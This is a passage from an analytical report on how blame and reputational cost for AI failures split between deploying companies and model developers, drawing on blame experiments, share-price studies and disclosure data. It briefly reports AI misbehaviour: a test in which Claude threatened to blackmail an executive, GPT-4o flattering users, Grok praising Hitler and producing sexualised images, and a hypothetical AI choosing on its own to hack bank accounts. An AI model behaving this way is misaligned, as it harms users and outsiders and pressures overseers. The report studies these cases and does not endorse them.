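| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and user took all of it, and some of the company's share too |

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean a shift of fault from the AI to the victim or user. If the company should absorb all the blame placed on the AI, blame leaked in both P099 and P033, and in 73% of the records that had blamed the AI. If it is enough for every share to grow in proportion, blame leaked in P033 but not P099, and in 27% of those records.

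The 27% is the better measure of whether people favour the company, because someone like P099 has only done the arithmetic and not changed their mind about anybody. It amounts to 26 records, or about 7% of the records that passed the checks. So when a company says "the AI did it", some people will accept the excuse and a few will end up blaming the customer, but most jurors never blamed the AI.

The customer in these stories is often partly at fault. In the weight-loss story, he ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor about his kidneys, and jurors gave him 64% of the fault on average. Moffatt did nothing comparable when he believed Air Canada's chatbot. Companies should not expect people to put much blame on a customer who simply trusted what a chatbot said.

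### Studies that treat the two firms as one

The mock jurors had no separate developer to blame, because a single company, Z Inc., had both "developed and deployed" the AI in every story. Nguyen and colleagues recognise that the developer and deployer can be different firms, as when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. They leave out how two such firms would divide responsibility because their experiment is about compensating victims. They regard the division as a matter of contract law, which the firms can resolve in a contract beforehand or a settlement afterwards.

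That is a sensible choice for their question, but it leaves out whom customers blame, which is what matters for reputation. Customers decide that without reading the contract, even though it can determine which firm pays.

The jurors' comments suggest that some of them would have blamed a separate developer. One gave the AI's share of the fault to "its maker", and another complained that "the developer" hadn't programmed guardrails to stop the AI from deleting data without asking. Both were talking about Z Inc., which the questionnaire called the deployer. They blamed the company for how it had built the system, but in a real supply chain a different firm does much of that work.

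People may also separate blame from payment. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an earlier study by Lima and others found that respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. If the public thinks this way about chatbots, a deployer could face angry customers even when most people think the developer should pay.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, combined the developer and deployer more directly, as a single option. They surveyed 815 people in the US to test whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and found little or no immediate effect. Some questions asked people to rank the user, "the developer or deployer", and the AI system by responsibility for a failure.

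Two of the failures are close to the cases in this debate. In one, a small restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. In the other, a chatbot's false answer about allergies leads to a life-threatening reaction. The answer options make people's rankings hard to interpret, because the restaurant both deploys the chatbot and "uses" it, and the customer uses it too. Someone who blamed the restaurant could have ranked either the user or the "developer or deployer" first.

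On a scale where 1 means most responsible, people who had not yet read anything about AI gave the user an average rank of about 1.8, the developer or deployer 2.0 and the AI 2.2. These averages cover six stories, and in most of them someone relied on a bad answer from the AI. In one, for example, a student copied it into his maths homework. Because the developer and deployer share one average, we can't tell from it how people would rank a deployer such as an airline against a developer such as OpenAI.

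In the survey, 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI, including one about a test in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much less favorably, but the average blame rank they gave the developer or deployer barely changed, from 1.96 to 2.01. A frightening story about a developer's model may therefore do little to make people blame developers for unrelated everyday errors. However, the group was small, and it ranked blame for different failures before and after reading.

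### Adding a developer to the story

People's willingness to blame a developer helps the deployer only if they blame the deployer less as a result. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its stories involve a private user rather than a deploying firm, so the results apply to deployers only by analogy.

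In one story, Henry asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank. In another, he tells it to hack them. The researchers first ran both stories without mentioning the developer. They then recruited new participants and added a developer who had behaved badly. In the first story it had failed to carry out adequate security tests. In the second it knew from its tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. People rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

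| Story | Developer mentioned? | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack | No | 49.7 | 73.8 | – |
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack | Yes | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Henry orders the hack | No | 86.8 | 47.5 | – |
| Henry orders the hack | Yes | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |

Mentioning the developer reduced the blame placed on Henry by 13 points when the AI chose to hack the bank, but not when Henry ordered the hack. Judgments of the AI were largely unchanged in the first case. A deployer that had done nothing obviously wrong might therefore benefit if people learned about a careless developer, while one that had given the chatbot bad instructions would not.

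The evidence for that 13-point fall is weak. The fall was barely statistically significant, and it was not significantly larger than the 5-point fall for the AI. The groups also differed in age, averaging 38 in the experiment without the developer and 46 in the one with it. And because the developer was always at fault, no one can tell from these figures whether merely learning that it existed would have made a difference.

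Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments gives a reason to doubt that the developer was needed to reduce blame on Henry. They left it out and instead described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the story where Henry only asked for money, blame on him fell to 28.2, lower than when the story included a negligent developer. Giving people more parties to think about may be enough to reduce blame. A deployer could then look less guilty just because its chatbot came through a long supply chain, even if nobody in the chain had been careless.

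People blamed the tool more than the language model in that story, by 79.3 to 69.9. If people judge companies the same way, a vendor whose software lets a model act would attract more blame than the model's developer, but the experiment covered only the components.

The bank hack did far more damage than the false refund advice, and the developer received the most blame for it unless Henry had ordered it. The argument from blame may therefore not extend to severe harms. When an AI system does something dangerous that nobody asked for, people may overlook the company or person using it and ask why the developer released it.

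### The nearest human

Other research suggests that blame falls on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug combination. People blame the nurse who was supposed to check its advice, although the nurse is only one part of a larger system that failed.

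*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) notes that this is a particular danger when the human's approval is only a rubber stamp. An operator may have to approve a decision without any means of checking it, and still take the blame if it is wrong. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for an AI's error. One psychiatrist thought the doctor would still be liable, as the person who is supposed to oversee the system.

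Experiments partly support the idea. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human, even though the teams did identical work. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles in their bank story, so that an AI asked for money and Henry decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Henry 93.9 points of blame, compared with 73.8 for the AI when it had made the same decision.

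But when the AI chose to hack the bank, people blamed it more than Henry, the nearest human. They blamed Henry far less than when he had ordered the hack, and letting the AI choose its own goal as well made no further difference. Companies now use AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and customers may come to hold the company less responsible for the system's mistakes. But they could still blame the company for how much freedom it gave the system.

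A deployer such as the airline has more control over the AI than a crumple zone like the nurse. Both are close to the harm and unable to inspect how the model works. But the airline chose its supplier, wrote the chatbot's instructions and can take it offline, while the nurse may have had no say in any of this. Blaming the airline is therefore more reasonable than blaming the nurse, and more likely to lead to a change.

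At an airline, the employee who approves the chatbot's difficult answers would be in the crumple zone. Customers angry with that employee are probably still angry with the airline, so blaming the employee doesn't protect the airline's reputation much. But it could affect safety, because a manager who can blame the employee has less reason to ask whether anyone could have spotted the error in the time available.

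### A direct test

Testing the claim requires an experiment that varies only what people know about the supplier. Everyone would read the same exchange, in which an airline's chatbot gives a passenger false refund advice. One group would see only the airline's name. A second would also learn that the chatbot runs on an outside company's model, but not which company's. A third would be told the company's name, say OpenAI. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the name from the effect of knowing that there is a supplier.

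The researchers should ask an open question about who is to blame before they list the companies. Otherwise they would repeat the problem with Lima and colleagues' questionnaire and prompt people to blame a developer they would never have thought of. They should also ask whether people would book with the airline again and whether they would use the developer's own products, because a passenger may blame OpenAI but avoid only the airline.

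The cause of the error should also vary. In some versions the refund page would be out of date, in others the model would invent a rule, and in others the story would give no cause, as in most news reports. If naming the developer reduced blame on the airline even when the airline's page was wrong, deployers could protect themselves by advertising their suppliers. News coverage linked Google to Woolworths' lines about a "mother" even though people had written them, which suggests that this could happen.

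Such an experiment would need only about 95 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point fall in blame, if ratings varied as much as they did in Carro and Lagnado's experiments. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 380 per group. Researchers could run the same test on an older kind of product, such as a car recalled because of a supplier's faulty airbag, to find out whether people treat AI developers differently from other suppliers.

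If people blamed the airline equally in all three groups, its exposure would not depend on whether they knew who its supplier was, and any blame on the developer would be additional. If they blamed the airline much less once they saw a well-known name, much of the deployer's extra exposure would come from the developer's anonymity. That extra exposure would then shrink whenever a chat window said "Powered by ChatGPT", as the one at the Chevrolet dealership did.

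## What an AI incident costs a company in reputation

A passenger who blames an airline for its chatbot's bad advice may still fly with it next month, because it has the cheapest ticket or the only direct flight. In that case her blame costs the airline nothing. Economists have tried to measure how much blame costs companies, mostly by tracking their share prices when bad news comes out.

### How economists measure a lost reputation

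A company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn. If they learn that it has misled its customers, and they expect some of those customers to leave, the price should fall. But share prices also move with the rest of the market, so researchers first estimate what the price would have done without the news. The difference between the actual change and that estimate is the *abnormal return*:

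abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual daily change when the market doesn't move. In an event study, researchers estimate both from a period before the news, then add up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days around the announcement.

Some of the fall has nothing to do with reputation, because investors also allow for the bills the company will have to pay. So researchers subtract those:

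reputational loss = abnormal fall in market value − fines − damages and compensation − repair costs

Suppose an airline is worth $2 billion when a newspaper reports that its chatbot has been giving false refund advice. Over three days its shares fall 3% while the market falls 1%. If β is 1.2 and α is zero, the shares should have fallen 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%, a loss of $36 million. The airline pays a $4 million fine, pays passengers $6 million in compensation and spends $2 million repairing the chatbot. The remaining $24 million of lost value is its reputational loss.

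That $24 million includes any other loss that researchers forget to subtract. If the airline had saved money by replacing call-centre staff with the chatbot, and investors now expect it to hire them back, the lost savings will look like damage to its reputation.

### Why losing customers disciplines a seller

The standard account of why reputation keeps sellers honest comes from Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. A seller can often make a quick gain by delivering less than it promised. Customers who can't easily sue can still stop buying. Klein and Leffler show that the seller will keep its promise if the future profits it would lose, discounted to today's value, exceed the gain from breaking it.

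The threat of losing customers motivates a seller only if it earns more on each sale than it would save by losing that sale. A company that only breaks even on a customer loses nothing when she leaves. Reputation therefore works best where prices are somewhat above the perfectly competitive level. Heavy advertising can also be a sign of reliability, since the spending pays off only if customers keep coming back.

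An airline is more likely to skimp on testing a chatbot than to set out to deceive people with it. Suppose an airline makes $20 a year from a regular passenger, which is worth $200 today at a discount rate of 10%. Skimping saves it $5 per passenger, but one passenger in ten gets a wrong answer bad enough to make her leave if she notices it and has another airline to switch to.

| Passenger | Future profit at stake | Chance of losing her | Expected loss |
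|---|---|---|---|
| Flies every year, can switch airlines | $200 | 10% | $20 |
| Flies every year, only one airline on her route | $200 | 1% | $2 |
| Flies once every ten years | about $13 | 10% | about $1.30 |
| Flies every year, notices one wrong answer in five | $200 | 2% | $4 |

The figures are invented, but only the first passenger gives the airline a reason to spend the $5.

The case in the last row may be the most common with chatbots. Moffatt found out that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong because the airline refused the refund. If the chatbot had told Moffatt that no reduced fare existed, Moffatt would probably have paid the full price and never learned of the error. Customers are least likely to notice the errors that save the company money, so the threat of losing customers does little to prevent those errors.

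News coverage can make up for some of this. A passenger who has never used an airline's chatbot may read about its mistake and book elsewhere, so the airline can lose many customers over a single mistake. But the mistakes that make good stories aren't necessarily the ones that hurt most customers, as DPD's swearing chatbot illustrated.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Event studies of ordinary corporate misconduct have a longer history than those of AI, and one of them isolates reputational damage unusually well. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) examines penalties that the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange imposed between 2001 and January 2011. The British authorities normally said nothing until they had finished, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together, whereas in the United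 States news of an investigation, a verdict, a fine and private lawsuits may come out over several years. Shareholder lawsuits hardly existed in Britain, so investors did not have to estimate the cost of future litigation.

The researchers started with 341 announcements and kept 40. They dropped those about individuals or unlisted companies, and those where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, the company had changed hands, or other news had come out at the same time. In 26 of the 40, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example through weak controls on money laundering. The window ran from the day before the announcement to the day after.

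| Share of company value | All 40 cases | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0% |
| Change left over for reputation | −1.41% | −2.31% | +0.43% |

On average, companies lost about nine times as much in reputation as they paid in fines. But the whole loss came from cases in which they had harmed customers or investors. Share prices rose slightly after harm to outsiders, but the rise was not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues also checked whether share prices had fallen because the companies had to give up profitable practices. If so, prices should have fallen further after misconduct that had clearly raised profits, and they did not.

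Environmental damage follows a similar pattern. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties, so little of the loss came from harm to their reputation. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo argued that regulators should impose much larger penalties when a company harms outsiders, because customers and investors don't punish it for that harm.

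These results suggest that an airline has something to lose when AI gives a passenger a wrong answer about her refund, because she is the airline's customer. They also suggest that the developer has less to lose from the same mistake, since its customer is the airline and the passenger is an outsider. If reputation works as it did in the British cases, the developer loses business over the wrong answer only if the airline minds enough to complain or leave.

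The same argument suggests that most severe harms would damage a company's reputation less, because the victims are outsiders. When someone uses a retailer's chatbot to help plan an attack, for example, the victims are outsiders to both the retailer and the developer. Fourteen cases of financial misconduct can't rule out that shoppers would avoid a retailer after something that shocking, but they are a reason not to assume that reputational losses grow in line with the harm.

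### Share prices after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is the broadest event study of AI failures. It covers 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and finds that they reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost a larger percentage of their value than big ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

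It makes sense that accuracy ranks first if investors mainly worry about losing customers, because customers run into inaccurate answers themselves. People who suffer from an unfair system, such as applicants whom a bank's software wrongly rejects, may never have been customers. Unfairness ranks lower because it costs the company less, but it may do just as much harm.

A small company's larger percentage loss can still be a smaller loss in dollars. A company worth $500 million loses $10 million if its value falls 2%, while a company worth $1 trillion loses $2 billion if its value falls 0.2%. The small company has more reason to worry about its survival, but the large one can justify spending far more on prevention. Several of the world's largest companies develop AI models, and a smaller percentage loss doesn't mean they have a weaker incentive to prevent failures. Song and colleagues compared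 failures by industry, company size, year and type, but those comparisons don't show whether companies that built their AI lose more than companies that bought it.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger figure, an average short-term abnormal loss of 21.04% across five US financial companies. That is eight times the fall that Armour and colleagues found after British companies harmed their customers or investors.

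With only five companies, one very large loss can produce an average of 21%, for example if four companies lost 5% and the fifth lost 85%. The companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than similar companies without incidents. Durongkadej and colleagues treat this as part of the damage, but it could also mean that some of the companies were already in trouble, and their share prices may have been falling for other reasons. The 21% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of what a typical chatbot error would cost a bank.

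The same study found that the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. This figure is also uncertain, but if an incident at one bank makes investors doubt every bank that uses AI, the others bear part of the cost. The bank that could have prevented the incident then has no reason to count the other banks' losses when it decides how much to spend on testing.

### Share prices before anything goes wrong

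Investors may also value companies less because they expect future AI incidents. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, tested for this using the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They reasoned that the release made investors think harder about both the benefits of AI and its risks, such as data breaches, discrimination and misinformation. If so, companies that manage social risks badly should have done worse than others after the release.

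The study used environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release to measure how well companies manage such risks. It excluded technology companies to focus on companies that adopt AI rather than those that develop it. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the fifth of companies with the worst ratings had an abnormal return of −2.9%, while the fifth with the best ratings gained about 1%.

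Several details are consistent with investors worrying about AI incidents. The gap was wider among companies with more exposure to AI, and it came from the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security. Options that pay out after a sharp fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies that managed social risks badly. Analysts' earnings forecasts changed no differently for badly rated companies than for well-rated ones, which makes it less likely that the badly rated companies were simply those that would profit less from AI. The gap appeared again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and newspapers linked the decision to disagreements about safety.

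If Ceccarelli and Wang are right, weak risk management hurts deployers even if no incident happens. Their result is therefore the best stock-market evidence that deployers have an incentive to be careful. It can't show that this incentive is stronger than developers', because their study excluded developers.

Another of their results is harder to believe. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought badly rated companies and bet against well-rated ones returned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. They interpret this as the extra return investors demanded for holding risky shares. But if investors had suddenly demanded that much more, the price of those shares should have collapsed in December 2022, and the gap between the two groups was only 4 percentage points. It seems more likely that the badly rated companies did well for some other reason, so the ratings may also have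 reflected something else in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) suggests that investors react to some kinds of AI risk and not others. It sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the type of AI risk they discuss, and estimates how sensitive each company's shares are to news of each type. For one type, the most sensitive shares returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive after the usual adjustments. But news of that type tended to come with more attention from policymakers and clearer rules, so investors may have been reacting to regulation rather than the prospect of an embarrassing failure.

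### A warning from research on cyberattacks

Researchers have studied the cost of cyberattacks in this way for over twenty years, and most have agreed that attacks reduce a company's value. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, re-examined incidents that news agencies had reported from 2012 to 2022. They found an average abnormal return of −0.89%, which was statistically significant at the 1% level under the usual test but not after two corrections.

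The first correction accounts for share prices varying more when there is news. If researchers judge a movement by how much the price varies in quiet weeks, ordinary nervousness among investors looks like a judgment of the company.

The usual test treats each incident as a separate piece of evidence, which is a problem when the companies resemble one another. The shares of two banks, for example, tend to rise and fall together even after researchers adjust for the market. Suppose a study has 120 incidents, and the abnormal returns of any two companies have a correlation of just 0.02. The variance of the average is then 1 + 119 × 0.02 = 3.4 times what it would be if the companies were independent, and the margin of error is 1.8 times as wide. A result that seemed to be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would accept, is only 1.4 standard errors away and could easily be chance.

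Studies of AI failures have the same problem if their incidents cluster in a few industries and recent years. The risk is greatest when every company has the same event date, as in the research on ChatGPT's release, because anything else that moved badly rated shares in those two weeks would affect all of them at once. Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for industry and company characteristics, but such controls remove only some of the risk.

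The corrections changed how confident we can be that the effect isn't zero, but the estimate stayed at −0.89%. Two effects also remained significant. Data leaks cost companies 1.3% on average, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost them 5.2%. Maréchal and colleagues found no significant effect of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Leaks expose customers' secrets, while ransomware may mostly inconvenience the company, so this again suggests that investors care most about harm to customers.

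Maréchal and colleagues also describe earlier research that looked directly at whether customers left. After data breaches, banks lost deposits and other companies' sales fell. In another study, the average cost of a cyber incident was $6 million, but the median was only $170,000, about as much as a company typically spends on IT security in a year. If AI failures are similar, most cost the deployer very little, and its main risk is a rare but very expensive failure.

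We can't learn much from share prices about incidents that cost a company little. Suppose an airline is worth $5 billion and its shares move by about 2% on an ordinary day. Over three days, those movements add up to about 3.5%, or $173 million. If a chatbot's mistake cost the airline $5 million in future profits, its value would fall by 0.1%, which is too little to detect among those movements. The effects of most chatbot failures that have made the news were probably too small to detect this way too. Private companies such as Aesthetify have no share price.

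There is no study of incidents in which the deployer and the developer were both publicly traded and the public knew both were involved. With such incidents, researchers could compare how much market value each company lost over the same days, in dollars and as a percentage. They would need many of them, because a loss noticeable at a retailer would be indistinguishable from the daily fluctuations in the value of a company the size of Alphabet.

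### Which risks companies tell investors about

Companies' warnings to investors are another sign of what they fear. Allmendinger and colleagues compared securities filings with 1,901 AI incidents. If deployers have the most to lose, they should be the most likely to have included warnings in those filings.

The researchers began with 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used Anthropic's Claude models to assign one of 24 types of risk to each incident and to each passage about AI in the filings. A person who labelled samples of both agreed closely with the main model. The 1,901 incidents are those for which a company had filed reports both before and after the incident. In 45% of them, the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began.

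Companies that only deployed the AI system had given such a warning the least often:

| The company's role in the incident | Type of risk already disclosed |
|---|---|
| Provided the system | 58% |
| Provided and deployed it | 38% |
| Only deployed it | 24% |

This is the opposite of what one would expect if the claim about deployers were true. But it is not strong evidence against the claim, because the three groups contain different companies. Tesla had already disclosed the type of risk in 93% of its incidents, which were mostly crashes involving driver assistance. The study doesn't count private drivers as deployers, so many of these crashes probably belong in the first row. Eight companies account for 87% of the incidents that any filing covered. They had given earlier warnings in 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies. The differences in the table may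 therefore partly reflect differences between a few technology giants and everybody else.

"Provider" here means the company that supplied the finished system, such as Tesla with its cars, not the developer of a general-purpose model. Counting companies that had supplied only a component, such as the model inside another company's product, added just 53 incidents. OpenAI does not appear because it was not filing these reports, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

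Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss failures particular to AI, such as a supplier changing a model's behaviour without telling the deployer. AI may also be a small part of a deployer's business. A chatbot error that would worry an airline's website manager may be too small to matter to the airline's investors. Size seems to have this effect even on technology companies. Amazon had disclosed the type of risk involved in only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72.

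That last explanation would count against the claim, because it would mean that deployers take the blame but that it does too little damage, relative to the rest of their business, for investors to care. The explanation about general warnings would not count against it, since a company can fear a failure without describing it as an AI risk.

The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, a much wider gap than the one between roles. The mix of companies in the sample doesn't fully explain this gap, since the share disclosed beforehand still differed by 52 percentage points among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds. The share of system failures whose type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 61% in 2016–2019 to 19% in 2024–2026. For harms to society, it was still 96% after 2023.

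The 2% depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With 24 categories, they did not count a warning that a chatbot might be inaccurate as a warning about damage to the wider information ecosystem, which seems right. With seven broader categories, such warnings do count, and the share of harms to society that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, still well above the 33% for system failures.

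Armour and colleagues found that investors ignored harm to outsiders, and companies appear to know this. When companies disclose a risk that their AI system will fail, they mostly describe the harm to themselves rather than to the people the system might hurt. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the category of AI safety and system failures, the relevant passages mentioned only harm to the company, such as fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation.

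### Why a warning is not the same as concern

Companies have reasons to disclose a risk that are unrelated to how much it worries them. A warning helps protect a company if shareholders later complain that they weren't told, and adding a sentence to an annual report costs almost nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found share prices fall less after an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk. A company can therefore reduce the cost of an incident by disclosing the risk, without making an incident less likely.

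The timing of the warnings suggests that many companies added them because others had. Of the 972 occasions in the study on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release, including 27% in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. Something similar happened with cybersecurity. After the regulator issued guidance in 2011, everybody began to include disclosures, and they became a poorer guide to which companies would suffer breaches.

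After an incident, companies rarely added information to what they had already written about the risk in their filings. When the filings already covered that type of risk, companies left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and changed it without adding anything about the risk after another 44%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents.

The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) reports that 38% of S&P 500 companies cited AI as a risk to their reputation in annual reports available by August 2025. Reputation was the most common AI concern, ahead of cybersecurity at 20%. These figures reflect what deployers say more than what developers say, because the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, contains many more deployers.

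The share of S&P 500 companies that mentioned any AI risk grew from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 72% by August 2025, according to Vien (2025), *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, released in April 2026 by the business research group The Conference Board, puts the share at 83% as of December 2025. The retailer Target first disclosed AI risks in March 2025, when it warned of "emerging ethical issues" with generative AI, according to Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI*.

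The largest group within the 38%, 45 companies, worried that AI projects would not deliver the promised results. Only 42 companies, about 8% of the index, told investors that AI used by customers might make errors or respond inappropriately. The Conference Board also counted just 18 companies that mentioned their dependence on cloud providers, software suppliers and other outside firms, and they described it as a cybersecurity risk.

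Boards may not yet be equipped to manage the reputational risks of AI. By the end of 2025, 51% of S&P 500 companies reported having directors with technology skills, but fewer than 3% reported having any with AI expertise.

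## The reputational and legal exposure of model developers

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are deployers as well as developers, because they offer their models directly to the public as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. People who think deployers have the stronger incentive tend to picture the developer as a supplier that the public never sees, which does not describe these four companies.

### A developer's own chatbot and everybody else's

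Someone who pays for ChatGPT is OpenAI's customer and can cancel after a bad answer, so OpenAI has the same kind of exposure as an airline with a chatbot. OpenAI's exposure is probably greater, since it appears in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet in the databases that Allmendinger and colleagues used.

Investors may also draw broader conclusions from a developer's mistakes than from a deployer's. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which Bard, its chatbot at the time, made a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The error can't explain the whole loss, because Microsoft had announced an AI search engine the day before and investors were worried that Google was falling behind. But they took Bard's answer as evidence about the future of Google's main business, and they would have less reason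 to judge an airline's future by its chatbot.

A developer has much less to fear from errors inside other companies' products. An airline's passenger, for example, isn't the developer's customer and usually doesn't know the developer's name. Reports named OpenAI or Google in three of the eight deployers' cases from 2022 to 2026, and neither company suffered any visible loss.

Lawyers look more persistently than journalists for the firms behind a product. In 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot from Character Technologies, sued that company and Google. Google had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology, and Garcia argued that it had also helped to create the model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, including a claim that Google had supplied a component of the product. The companies agreed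 to settle in January 2026. Google's ties to Character Technologies were much closer than a developer's usually are to a company that deploys its model, but the case shows that a firm can be taken to court over a product even if users don't see its name.

A developer's two kinds of exposure are connected because the same model often serves both consumers and businesses. If ChatGPT's users complain about invented facts and OpenAI trains its model to invent fewer, an airline's chatbot that runs on the model improves too. The developer's concern for its own brand can then protect passengers without any pressure from the airline. This works only for failures that occur in both chatbots. It also doesn't work if the developer fixes its own chatbot with a filter or a new system prompt, which its business customers don't receive.

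### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version praised almost anything. In widely shared screenshots, it complimented absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April, began restoring the previous version the next day, and finished about a day later.

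In a blog post on 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It promised to let such concerns block a release in future.

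In this case users' complaints led the developer to change the model itself within four days, without any visible push from a court, a regulator or a business customer. But users had also helped cause the problem by giving flattering responses high ratings, and they objected only once the flattery became ridiculous. The threat of losing customers does little to stop milder flattery, because customers enjoy it.

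The milder version of GPT-4o, to which OpenAI returned when it withdrew the update, may have been the more dangerous one. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents blame the chatbot's agreeableness, among other things. He died two weeks before the update, so withdrawing it took ChatGPT back towards the behaviour they complain about. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users missed the older model's warmth that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. It did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

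### Grok's scandals

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised tighter checks. Those checks did not prevent a second failure in July, when Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, rather than the model itself. The change had included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people. xAI removed the instruction within a day and apologised.

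xAI lost little government business over Grok's posts about Hitler. Six days after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Wired reported that the agency that buys technology for the federal government had dropped Grok from a planned deal because of the posts, but the agency signed an agreement with xAI in September.

At the end of 2025, users found that Grok would undress people in photographs. Most of the victims were women, and many of the images showed teenagers, according to *Grok-Skandal* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Within days, xAI said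 it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing, but Reuters journalists who tested it in February could still get such images.

Customers made the images, and most of the people in the photographs were outsiders. The risk of losing customers was therefore a reason not to restrict the feature, and most of the visible pressure to do so came from governments. This fits what Armour and colleagues found about harm to outsiders.

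SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, disclosed these risks to investors. In a draft filing that Satter, Wang and Dastin reported on for Reuters, it warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into Grok's images, "which has occurred in the past". In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, SpaceX wrote that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry "heightened risks, including reputational harm", and could lead to a backlash from users or advertisers. It offered the modes anyway, presumably because it expected them to bring in more than they would cost.

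SpaceX's IPO filing also disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad and several class action lawsuits, according to Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Investors still put $75 billion into the company when it sold shares in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). This is weak evidence that they didn't mind the Grok scandal, because SpaceX is also a rocket and satellite company.

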